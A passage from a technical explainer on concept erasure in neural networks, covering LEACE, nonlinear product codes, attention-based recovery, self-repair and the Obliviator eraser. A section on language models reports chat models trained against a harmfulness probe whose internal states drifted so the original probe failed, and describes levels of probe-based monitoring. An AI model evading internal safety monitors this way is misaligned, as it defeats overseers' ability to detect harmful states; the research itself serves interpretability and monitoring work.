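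$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|.$$

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $|x|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is about 0.80 in the first group and 2.39 in the second. The layer has turned the difference in spread into a difference in averages, which a linear reader can use. Guessing the second group whenever $|x|$ exceeds 1.57 is right 74% of the time, compared with 62% for the best single threshold on $x$ before the layer.

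The layer added no information. The two groups' densities cross at 1.57, so no method can identify the group from this coordinate with more than 74% accuracy. LEACE also permanently removed some information, since the coordinate it deleted would have identified the group 84% of the time by itself.

The weights don't have to be well chosen either. ReLU is convex, so any unit whose only input is $x$ has a higher average output in the group with the larger spread. A single unit with weight $+1$ averages 0.40 in the first group and 1.20 in the second. A second LEACE edit after the pair of units would make each unit's average equal across the groups again, but it would leave $0.80+x/2$ in one unit and $0.80-x/2$ in the other. Subtracting the second from the first gives $x$, so another pair of ReLU units can compute $|x|$ again.

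### The Waterbirds experiment

The receiver here is a later layer of the sender itself. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this case in DINOv2, an image model. They used Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In their version, the background matched the class for all 2,066 training birds, so nothing in the labels favored using the bird over the background. The concept to erase was the background. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds.

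They applied LEACE at layer 9 while the whole network continued to train. At that layer, the background direction estimated before training now detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, both linear detectors had recovered. (On new images, linear guardedness does not hold a linear probe to exactly 0.5.)

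LEACE had equalised the average representations of land and water images, but the way features varied together still differed between the two groups. Pictured as clouds of points, the groups had the same centre but different tilts. Part of this difference was visible in just two dimensions, where a nonlinear probe scored 0.842.

The probes show that the background became linearly readable again, but not how much the classifier used it. To assess that, Fel and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. At layer 9, training penalties that discouraged use of the background gave accuracies between 85.9% and 93.8%, and outperformed LEACE and the other erasers. The erasers' lower accuracy is consistent with the classifier still using the background, but damage to the features of the birds could also explain it.

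As in the astronomy study, it is uncertain how the information reached the later layers. The nonlinear probe's high score shows that the edited layer held enough information for them to decode, but attention could also have brought some of it in from other parts of the image.

### Why a ReLU layer carries a product code

The paper's explanation is that ReLU layers store products of features, which linear erasers leave in place. Let $b$ be the concept and $a$ another feature that the network needs for its task. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\tfrac12(u+|u|)$, a unit that adds the two outputs

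$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)=\tfrac12\big(a+\max(|a|,|b|)\big)+\tfrac12(b+m),\qquad m=\frac{ab}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

The first part is the same for $b$ and $-b$, so it does not reveal the sign of the concept. In the second part, $b/2$ is the linear code and $m$ is a compressed product, which has the sign of $ab$ and the magnitude of the smaller of $|a|$ and $|b|$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and symmetric around zero, $m$ is uncorrelated with $b$, so a linear eraser need not remove it.

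A small case makes this concrete. Let $a$ be $2$ or $-2$ and $b$ be $1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the representation contains $a$ and $b$ as well as the unit's output. LEACE then deletes $b$ and subtracts $b/2$ from the output:

| $a$ | $b$ | Output before erasure | Output after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
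| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

After the erasure, the output averages 1 for both values of $b$. But when $a$ is 2, the higher output means that $b$ is 1, and when $a$ is −2, the higher output means that $b$ is −1. This is the four-cluster arrangement from the first section, with $a$ and $m$ as the two axes.

The next ReLU layer can undo the code by repeating the operation that created it:

$$\tfrac12\big(|a+m|-|a-m|\big)=\mathrm{sign}(b)\,\min(|a|,|b|).$$

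Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so four units are enough. The result has the sign of $b$, and a linear reader can use it directly.

A real layer has many units with different weights, and their compressed products combine into a smoother version. In small networks that Fel and colleagues trained, a simple formula explained 92–94% of the variation in the code. The formula multiplies the concept by weighted sums of the other features and divides the result by the length of the input vector.

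A network can form the nonlinear code without training. In a network with random weights, after the concept's linear direction was erased, a linear probe could not detect the concept, but a nonlinear probe explained 94–95% of its variation. Any ReLU unit that receives the concept together with another feature has an output that partly reflects the product of the two.

A product code also produces the pattern found at layer 9. When $b$ is positive, $a$ and $m$ rise together, and when $b$ is negative, one rises as the other falls, so the clouds share a centre and tilt in opposite directions. Fel and colleagues caution that DINOv2's covariances show that information remained in how features vary together, not that it took the form of this formula.

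### Why repeated erasure strengthens the code

If training continues after an erasure, the network has an easier way to recover a useful concept than decoding a product. Suppose an encoder produces a representation, a fixed projection $P$ deletes the concept's direction, and a linear head with weights $w$ makes the prediction. Let $u$ be the vector along which the encoder writes the concept $Z$, and let $\delta$ be the prediction minus the correct value. Gradient descent on squared error changes $u$ at the rate

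$$\dot u=-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta Z].$$

In a well-trained model the error is uncorrelated with $Z$, so this rate is zero. Erasure removes the term $\beta Z$ that the concept contributed to the prediction. If $Z$ has variance 1 and is independent of the other features, $\mathbb{E}[\delta Z]$ becomes $-\beta$, and $u$ starts to grow at the rate $\beta Pw$. This growth begins at the first training step, even if the erasure left no trace of the concept in the representation, because the encoder still receives the concept in its input.

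The new copy lies along $Pw$, the direction the head already uses to read the other features, so a second erasure that deletes this copy also deletes some of those features.

Fel and colleagues tested the theory in a network with one ReLU block before the erasure and another after it. The inputs were one concept and six other features, all independent, and the label depended on all seven. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the concept and 60.8% without it. They trained the network normally for 10,000 steps, erased the direction that covaried with the concept, and trained for 6,000 more. They repeated the experiment from five random starts.

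With the erasure held fixed, a linear probe could read the concept perfectly again within 100 steps, and accuracy returned to its maximum. A fresh erasure then reduced accuracy to between 42% and 56% during the first 1,000 steps. This is lower than the accuracy without the concept, as expected from the overlap with the other features.

An engineer who notices the new linear copy might recompute the erasure regularly. When the erasure was updated every 20 steps, the network at first rebuilt a linear copy after each update. But between steps 600 and 800, accuracy immediately after an update rose to within one percentage point of the maximum in all five runs. By the end, just before an update, a linear probe explained only 12–27% of the variation in the concept, while a nonlinear probe explained 95–96%. The product code had grown from 8–9% of the representation's typical size to 27–29%.

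Each update deletes the linear copy but not the product code, so progress on the code accumulates. This progress is slow at first because the code and the next block's decoder each help little while the other is weak. The linear copy appears first because it needs no new decoder.

When the team removed the block after the erasure, leaving a linear head, the network could not get around the erasure in this way. The code was still present, but the linear head could not read it. Accuracy fell to chance because each update also removed part of the other features.

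It is less clear how often the erasure must change for training to produce the nonlinear code instead of a linear copy. In a single run of a similar network, updating the erasure every 20 steps still produced a linear copy, and only updates every 10 steps or fewer produced the nonlinear code. In the five-run experiment, updating every 20 steps was enough.

### Telling drift, a nonlinear code and removal apart

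A concept that moves to a new direction has drifted. The original probe may miss it, just as it misses a concept that survives only in a nonlinear code or has disappeared from the layer. Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original probe fixed than the one before. The table shows what each level should detect in the simplest cases.

| Level | Detector | Drift | Nonlinear code | Removal from the layer |
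|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original linear probe | Can fail | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe, same layer | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe, same layer | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Probe at another layer | Can work | Works after decoding | Depends on the layer |
| 5 | Separate model reading the input or output | Not a test of the layer | Not a test of the layer | Not a test of the layer |

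Drift appeared in Waterbirds when the team penalised the classifier for responding to a fixed background direction. The encoder moved its encoding of the background to another direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the penalised direction often enough counteracted this. With an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95%.

The clearest case of removal came from penalizing how strongly the classifier's output responded to the background direction, multiplied by how much of the background lay along that direction. Training can lower this product by reducing either factor. At DINOv2's last layer, the encoder reduced the amount of background, so land and water images of the same class of bird moved closer together. The removal was not always complete. In one set of runs, refitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell from 0.98 to 0.84, still well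 above chance. When the team blocked the part of the training signal that acted on the amount of background, the classifier stopped using the background but the encoder kept it.

Success at level 3 proves that information remains, but failure is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a larger probe or more training data might succeed. Fel and colleagues argue that their nonlinear probe has more capacity than the classifier above the last layer, so the classifier cannot use any information the probe fails to recover. This argument concerns usable information, and it applies to that classifier but not to a more capable receiver.

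Level 4 is the most relevant to reconstruction. If linear probes fail at one layer and work at the next, the concept has become easier to read between the two layers, though it could have reached the second by another path. None of the five levels measures whether the network uses the concept. In the small network, accuracy just after a fresh erasure did measure this, because the network could not score above 60.8% without the concept.

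### Frozen encoders and the last layer

The random network and the CelebA results show that a nonlinear code does not depend on continued training. Training can strengthen the code and make later layers better at decoding it.

Erasure worked much better when DINOv2 was frozen. Fel and colleagues erased background information from the final representation and trained only a classifier on top. With LEACE, worst-group accuracy came close to that of training on balanced data, whether the classifier was linear or had three layers with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The three-layer classifier could in principle have decoded any background information that remained in nonlinear form, and doing so would have helped it fit the training labels, but it evidently relied on the birds. The only detector reported for this setting is the original linear probe, whose accuracy fell to near chance. The experiment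 therefore shows that a new nonlinear classifier need not use whatever background information remains, but it doesn't establish that all of it was removed.

The result at layer 9 also did not recur when the team erased the background at the last layer of a trainable DINOv2. There, the background became unreadable to linear and nonlinear probes together. Just before the edit, with LEACE refitted at every training step, a nonlinear probe never beat a linear one by more than 0.004, so training had not moved the background into a nonlinear code. The team's explanation is that the classifier after the last layer is linear and could not use such a code, which agrees with the control in the small network. However, the classifier in the main trainable-encoder experiments is described as having nonlinear GELU layers, so the explanation may not apply to all of these runs.

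Training can also destroy information that a frozen encoder would preserve. *Hidden not Deleted* suppressed one output of a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. With the encoder fixed, restoring one saved parameter raised the output's AUROC from about 0.50 to 0.82. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the rest of the network, the same repair reached only 0.50, and a linear probe of the hidden state fell from 0.87 to 0.51. Even training only the other outputs could weaken the feature. The autoencoder's training objective penalised the suppressed output, whereas in Waterbirds the background helped to predict the label. Whether further training restores or weakens a concept thus depends on whether the training objective rewards using it.

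### Evidence from language models

The language-model experiments in Fel and colleagues' paper mostly show drift. In one, they trained two chat models to lower the harmfulness score that a linear probe assigned to their internal states, and refitted the probe after every update. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6, while a new linear probe reached about 0.85. After longer training, a nonlinear probe scored only 0.02–0.04 higher than a linear one, about the same gap as in a model trained without the penalty. A model trained to avoid reading a forbidden file showed the same pattern, as did the sycophancy experiment. All of these experiments used penalties or rewards, which discourage a concept without deleting it, so they did not recreate the condition under which the small network developed its nonlinear code.

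An original probe can fail even without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions associated with the language of a text from several models' hidden states. The original probe's accuracy fell substantially in most of the models, but refitted linear probes could still identify the language, so the edit had left linear information behind. The experiment did not pass the edited states to later layers, so it provides no evidence about recovery there.

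Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested recovery directly in a frozen language model in an earlier paper, *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used INLP to remove a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from one layer of BERT. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors and trained a new probe at each of them. Removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points compared with the unedited network, while removal at later layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

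The number of layers left to run can only partly explain the recovery, although more layers did give the network more chances to rebuild the information. When the experimenters hid each word from BERT, so it had to infer the part of speech from context, the pattern reversed. Probes at later layers then reached only 33–42% accuracy after removal at the second layer. One plausible reason is that, when the word is visible, an early vector still identifies it after the edit. Since the word largely determines its part of speech, later layers could then recompute the part of speech nonlinearly.

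Elazar and colleagues did not test that explanation, and attention could also have brought back clues from neighbouring words.

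## How erased information returns from other parts of the network

Attention can copy a concept back from vectors that the eraser did not edit, such as the one at "she" in the CV example. An attention head adds to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ a weighted sum of the vectors it reads:

$$x_i'=x_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\,Vx_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $V$ is a matrix that the network learned in training. If the weights were the same for every input, the covariance with the concept would be

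$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i',Z)=\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,Z)+V\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,Z).$$

LEACE at position $i$ sets $\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,Z)$ to zero, but unedited positions that covary with the concept still contribute to the sum. The concept can therefore become linearly readable again at the edited position, without any nonlinear decoding.

Later layers can also recompute a concept from related features, as BERT may have recomputed a word's part of speech from the word itself. They could similarly infer a candidate's gender from a vector that still identifies the name. This is technically another nonlinear code, but unlike a leftover difference in variance, the name is useful in itself, and an eraser can't fully remove the gender it implies without damaging the information about the name.

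### Recovery within one attention step

The method in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* narrows down how the network recovered its erased measure of spatial extent. The network represents each galaxy as nine tokens for brightness and dust measurements and 576 tokens for image patches. The eraser edited the vectors at all 585 positions after the first of the network's twelve blocks, so the next attention step received only edited vectors.

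However, the study fitted the eraser to the average of the vectors over all positions. This guarantees that the covariances with spatial extent add up to zero across positions, but the covariance at a single position can still be large. Suppose an image has two patches, a centre and an edge. In a compact galaxy their brightnesses are 9 and 1, and in an extended galaxy of the same total brightness they are 6 and 4. The average is 5 for both galaxies, so it does not distinguish them. An attention head that gives the centre a weight of 0.8 and the edge 0.2 produces 7.4 for the compact galaxy and 5.6 for the extended one.

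The real network has heads that weight positions unevenly. In the first block, the head that best encoded spatial extent attended most to bright patches. The second block's attention may have recovered the measure by weighting positions unevenly, or it may have read a nonlinear code in the edited vectors. Fitting a separate eraser at each position would help distinguish these explanations.

Information about spatial extent was also spread across many heads before the erasure. A linear probe on the best head of the first block explained 76.7% of the variation, and a probe on the other eleven heads together explained 77.1%. Removing the best head had almost no effect on the model's redshift predictions.

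Redshift, which was not erased, followed a different pattern. The table gives the share of variation that a linear probe explained at four points in the network.

| Point in the network | Extent, no erasure | Extent, after erasure | Redshift, no erasure | Redshift, after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
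| End of block 6 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 |

One attention step restored redshift almost completely, but the gap between the edited and unedited networks then widened from 0.006 to 0.054, because later blocks normally improve the redshift estimate and did so less in the edited network. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels left a gap of only 0.011 by the end, so most of the loss was specific to erasing spatial extent.

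The study concludes that the still-readable version of spatial extent did not fully replace the erased one. A plausible reason is that the refitted probe can read spatial extent wherever it is now encoded, whereas the later blocks have fixed weights suited to its original form. A receiver inside the network may therefore recover less usable information than the refitted probe does.

### Rebuilding from an intact source

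A network may be able to recompute an erased concept if it still has the information it first computed the concept from. This is easiest to observe in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two of these models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*.

Ouro, which has the greater effective depth, runs its 48 layers four times. It was trained to predict the next word from the state at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid gave it a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and tracked the unstated concept *Italy*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes at one layer affect a later layer on average, then uses that linear map to read which words a state favours. In the first loop, the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear". *Italy* appeared in the second loop and remained readable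 in the third and fourth.

The linear map from the second loop to the third did not carry *Italy* across, although the concept was readable in both loops. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its result into a form close to output words, from which the next loop recomputes the concept. An ablation (the removal of a component or direction) must therefore cover every remaining loop. The linear map's failure alone does not prove that the concept is recomputed, since it could also have passed between the loops in nonlinear form.

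They also mention that ablating one direction had no effect, but ablating ten did. Later loops may re-derive a single direction from what remains but not a larger set. It is also possible that the ten directions included more of the copies that already existed, or that removing them did more general damage.

Their second model, Huginn, gives stronger evidence of recomputation. It repeats a four-layer core, here 16 times, and feeds the encoded input back in at every repetition. When Wang and Reid cut off this input from the eighth repetition onwards, the correct answer's median rank among possible words fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000, which is close to chance. When they instead substituted the encoded input of a prompt that differed in one word, the model's output switched to the answer for the new prompt in all 30 configurations, even when they made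 the substitution as late as the twelfth repetition. The network was continually recomputing the answer from the input, although the answer had seemed to persist through all 16 repetitions. The experiment shows how a network could undo an erasure, but it did not test this directly, because it changed the source of a concept instead of using an eraser.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, did measure what happens after an erasure, but the erased quantity was not a concept in the input. It was an interaction between two sets of fine-tuning changes that Zhu had added to one model's weights, for example one set for writing code and one for safety. For each prompt, Zhu ran the model with neither change, with each change alone and with both, and calculated

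$$I=h^{AB}-h^{A0}-h^{0B}+h^{00},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and the superscripts show which changes are present. If one entry of the state is 10 with neither change, 13 with $A$, 12 with $B$ and 17 with both, the interaction is $17-13-12+10=2$. Erasing it replaces 17 with 15, the value expected if the two changes simply added up.

Before collecting the data, Zhu recorded a prediction that after erasure at depth 8 of a 28-block network, the interaction would return to between 30% and 95% of its original size by the end of the network. It returned to about 99%, in almost exactly its original direction. After erasure at depth 14 it returned to 94%, and after depth 20 to 84%. Early erasures had almost no lasting effect on the output, while erasure at depth 25 removed 56% of the interaction's measured effect for the code and safety pair.

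Both fine-tuning changes were still in the weights of every later block, so those blocks could generate the interaction again. They may not be able to do this for a concept that enters only through the input. The result therefore shows how completely erased information can return under favourable conditions, but it does not predict how often an erased concept will return. It agrees with the part-of-speech experiment in BERT, where later probes were also more accurate after removal at early layers than after removal at late layers.

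Even when Zhu pushed the interaction in the wrong direction, it returned to nearly its original direction, but the state as a whole never rejoined its original course. As with redshift, the return of one quantity did not mean that the edit had left no other effects.

### Erasing at every layer

In 2023, *LEACE* proposed concept scrubbing, which repeats the erasure throughout the network. The procedure has three steps:

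1. Collect the vectors entering the first layer for a sample of text, fit LEACE to them and apply the edit.
2. Run the layer on the edited vectors, fit a new eraser to its output and edit that output.
3. Continue in the same way to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited network could fail to remove the concept when they all run together.

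The original experiment scrubbed part-of-speech information from the LLaMA and Pythia language models. It used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to test the models. As a control, it deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the language-modelling loss for four of the seven models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

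| Model | No edit | Random deletion | Scrubbing with LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing raised the loss to 2.5 times its original value for LLaMA 7B and to more than five times for Pythia 12B. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. But scrubbing made three of the four Pythia models worse than the frequency-only predictor, which also has no information about the grammar of the preceding words. The edits must therefore have disrupted other computations too, which suggests that reliance on parts of speech doesn't explain the whole increase.

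The random control does not measure this disruption well, because random directions usually contain much less of a vector's variation than part-of-speech directions do. The choice of eraser also mattered. SAL, an older method that does not adjust for correlations between features, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24.

Erasing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time did much less damage in the same paper. Accuracy and loss changed only mildly for erasures up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. *LEACE* infers that the concept's effect on BERT's predictions is concentrated at layer 11. Alternatively, later layers may have recovered the information after it was erased from earlier ones. Testing each layer alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

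Scrubbing only at each block's input also allows attention inside the block to restore the concept before the feed-forward part runs. In the galaxy model, one attention step was enough to do this. The feed-forward part could then use the concept before the next eraser removed it. Nonlinear codes can pass through all of these erasers. The language-model experiment measured loss but did not check whether a nonlinear probe could still identify parts of speech.

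*LEACE* suggested scrubbing a concept during training, but left open whether the network would bypass the scrubbing by learning to encode the concept nonlinearly. In later experiments by Fel and colleagues, small networks did this when the erasure changed often enough.

### Backup heads and counterweights

A network can also recover its behaviour without recovering the erased concept. Researchers call it self-repair when ablating one component changes the output less than expected because other components compensate. A well-studied case is GPT-2 Small completing prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Three attention heads normally help write that name to the output.

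In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three. The model's preference for the correct name over the other one, measured as the difference between their scores before conversion to probabilities, fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads compensated for much of the loss, as their direct contribution to the correct name rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their pre-ablation outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' output helped preserve the model's answer.

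Normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, could have caused part of this. If an ablation shrinks a vector, normalisation enlarges what remains. But when the scaling factors were fixed at their original values, about 80% of the increase in the backups' importance remained, so rescaling was not the main cause.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that such components become active in response to damage. They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They adjusted the signal in these core neurons and measured how much other units, such as neurons in later layers, supported the correct verdict.

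They express the size of each intervention as a dose $\lambda$. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the core neuron's activations on a statement and on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and let $\Delta$ be the matching statement's activation minus the original's. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of $1$ leaves the neuron unchanged, $0$ removes the difference between the two statements, and $-1$ gives the neuron the value from the opposite statement. For doses between $-1$ and $1$, Ahmad and colleagues describe a later unit's contribution by a straight line:

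$$E(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its support for the correct verdict rises as the core signal weakens. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65–91% of the variation at intermediate doses, depending on the model. The units showed no sign of a threshold at which they switched on. However, Ahmad and colleagues had selected units associated with words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other units.

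Some apparent repair also comes from the value used in the ablation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of $-2$ for the true statement, which makes its signal for "false" twice as strong as the actual false statement would. A counterweight then pushes towards "true", which looks like repair. For the false statement, the same zero is a dose of $+2$, and the counterweight pushes towards the wrong answer. The ablated neuron has the same value in both cases, so a unit that reads only this neuron gets no information about which statement is true.

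The two accounts overlap, though they use different terms. Gong and colleagues' backup heads were not entirely dormant before the ablation, because they already supported the correct name. A unit that helps a little at first and more after the ablation also has a negative $\gamma$, and would count as a counterweight if its response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the GPT-2 name task followed their law, all seven as counterweights. Gong and colleagues saw the backups' contribution grow as they removed more of the three main heads, which fits a proportional response.

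Holding units at their original outputs can't show whether they act as a backup or a counterweight. It prevents a backup from increasing its support and a counterweight from reducing its opposition, so the result should be worse either way. But a backup that switches on should contribute little until the main signal falls below some level, while a standing counterweight should also respond to small changes.

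### Evidence that would identify re-derivation

To separate re-derivation from compensation, an experiment must measure whether the concept itself returns, because either one can produce the correct output. It should first set the edited signal to a neutral value and include cases with each value of the concept. At a dose of 0, a unit that reads only the core signal can't distinguish the two statements in a pair, so if it still contributes to the correct verdict, it must have information from another route. After concept erasure, a linear probe refitted at a later layer provides a similar test, because a counterweight that shifts both groups by the same amount doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

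If a probe finds the concept after erasure, later layers may have either recomputed it or received an existing copy. A copy should be readable in other heads or positions before the erasure, and should remain there whether or not the experimenter edits the representation. Blocking the attention connections from those places should then prevent recovery. If the concept still returns, later layers may have computed it from related features or decoded it from the edited vector.

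A more direct test is to change the suspected source, as the input substitution in Huginn did. For a CV, an experimenter could erase gender at the candidate's name and replace the vectors at "she" with those from an otherwise identical CV that says "he". If a later layer then represents the candidate as male, the information came from the pronoun. If it still represents the candidate as female, the information came from another position or survived the erasure at the name.

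## Erasers built to stop nonlinear receivers, and their cost

LEACE leaves nonlinear codes behind because it equalises only the average representations of the groups. It can be extended to also equalise the averages of nonlinear functions of the representation, such as squares and products of its coordinates. In the four-cluster example, the product of the two coordinates has opposite signs for women and men, so an eraser that uses this product can find and remove that difference.

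Kernel methods make this practical for very long lists of functions. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two vectors are, and it equals the dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(y)$ of their lists of function values, or features. An algorithm that needs only these dot products can therefore use the features without computing them, even if the list is infinite.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applied the R-LACE game in such a feature space. The method deletes one direction from the features, then trains a small network to map each original vector to a vector of the same dimension whose features match the edited ones. In tests on GloVe and BERT, a kernel classifier still identified gender more than 99% of the time after linear erasure. Kernel erasure stopped classifiers that used the same kernel as the eraser, but classifiers with other kernels recovered gender.

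A one-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Let the features be $x$ and $x^2$. In the first group, $x$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In the second, $x$ is $0$ with probability 3/4 and $2$ or $-2$ with probability 1/8 each. In both groups $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 1, so no linear predictor built on these two features has a lower average loss than a constant guess. But $x^2$ is always 1 in the first group and always 0 or 4 in the second, so a reader that checks whether $x^2$ is close to 1 always identifies the group correctly. Even a pair of ReLU units can separate the group averages, because together they can compute $|x|$, which averages 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

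Adding more features does not solve the problem, because the receiver can apply its own nonlinear functions to whatever the eraser passes on. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) states that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against linear readers of that space.

### How Obliviator reduces dependence

Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, applies the nonlinear functions to the edit's output instead of its input. It looks for an edited representation $X'$ such that no smooth function of $X'$ covaries with any function of the concept.

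The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how far an edit is from this goal. Take a function $f$ of the representation and a function $g$ of the concept, both of size 1 in the sense defined by their kernels. This limit on size keeps the functions smooth, since a sufficiently jagged function could fit any finite sample by chance. Let $\sigma_1$ be the largest covariance between $f(X')$ and $g(Z)$ that any such pair achieves, $\sigma_2$ the largest for a pair orthogonal to the first, and so on. Then

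$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X',Z)=\sum_i\sigma_i^2.$$

With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one, HSIC is zero exactly when $X'$ and $Z$ are independent. The estimate from $n$ cases is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of representations, $L$ holds the similarities between their concept values, and $H$ subtracts averages. The estimate is large when cases with the same concept value also tend to have similar representations.

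Obliviator alternates between two steps. In round $i$, it first trains a small network that turns the current representation $X_i$ into a new one, $R_i$, by minimising

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R_i,Z)-\tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R_i,X)-\tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R_i,X_i)-\tau_3\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R_i,Y).$$

The first term penalises dependence on the concept. The other terms, with weights $\tau$, reward dependence on the original representation $X$, the round's input and the task label $Y$. The last term is omitted when there are no task labels.

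The second step searches for functions of $R_i$ that covary strongly with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$ but have zero covariance with the concept. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. The values of the strongest functions become the input to the next round, which makes the useful information easier for the next network to extract. Akbari and colleagues also tried training a single network instead of a series. Accuracy on gender and on the task fell at first, then levelled off before gender accuracy reached chance.

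### What Obliviator costs

Akbari and colleagues' main dataset, Bias in Bios, contains online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Two more datasets contain tweets labelled with dialect, as a stand-in for race, and with either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user. After each round, they trained new classifiers on the edited representations, which gave them a curve of task accuracy against remaining leakage.

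On BERT representations, Obliviator brought the attackers close to chance in all three datasets. The other methods tested were INLP, a kernel version of SAL, adversarial training, and FaRM and KRaM, which train a network to spread out the representations within each group. Against the best of these, attackers still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned for the task. Obliviator also had the highest task accuracy at every level of leakage. For a classifier trained on Obliviator's output for the mention task, the gap between the two dialects in how often it gave each answer fell from 0.219 to 0.006.

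Most of the computation is spent removing the last few points of attacker accuracy. For gender in an unmodified BERT, without task labels, lowering the attackers' accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, but lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. In a fine-tuned BERT, lowering it from 63% to chance took 4,226 of the 4,364 seconds.

The loss in task accuracy depends on how strongly the task and the concept are correlated in the data. In a controlled test, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and gave sad tweets the opposite mix. The table shows sentiment accuracy, in percent, as Obliviator reduced attackers' accuracy at guessing race.

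| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | No erasure | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

They attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which makes the estimate of HSIC less accurate. Some loss would occur even with a perfect estimate. Suppose that each dialect accounts for half of the tweets, and that 80% of tweets in one dialect and 20% in the other are happy. A classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect must label the same share $q$ of each group "happy". It is wrong for at least $|0.8-q|$ of the first group and $|q-0.2|$ of the second. These error rates add up to at least 0.6, so average accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

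With representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and with task labels, full erasure of gender only mildly reduced profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the trade-off therefore reflects what a model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. A better representation can reduce the loss of accuracy, but by the same arithmetic, independence from gender rules out perfect accuracy as long as professions differ in their share of women.

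### Matching whole distributions with a projection

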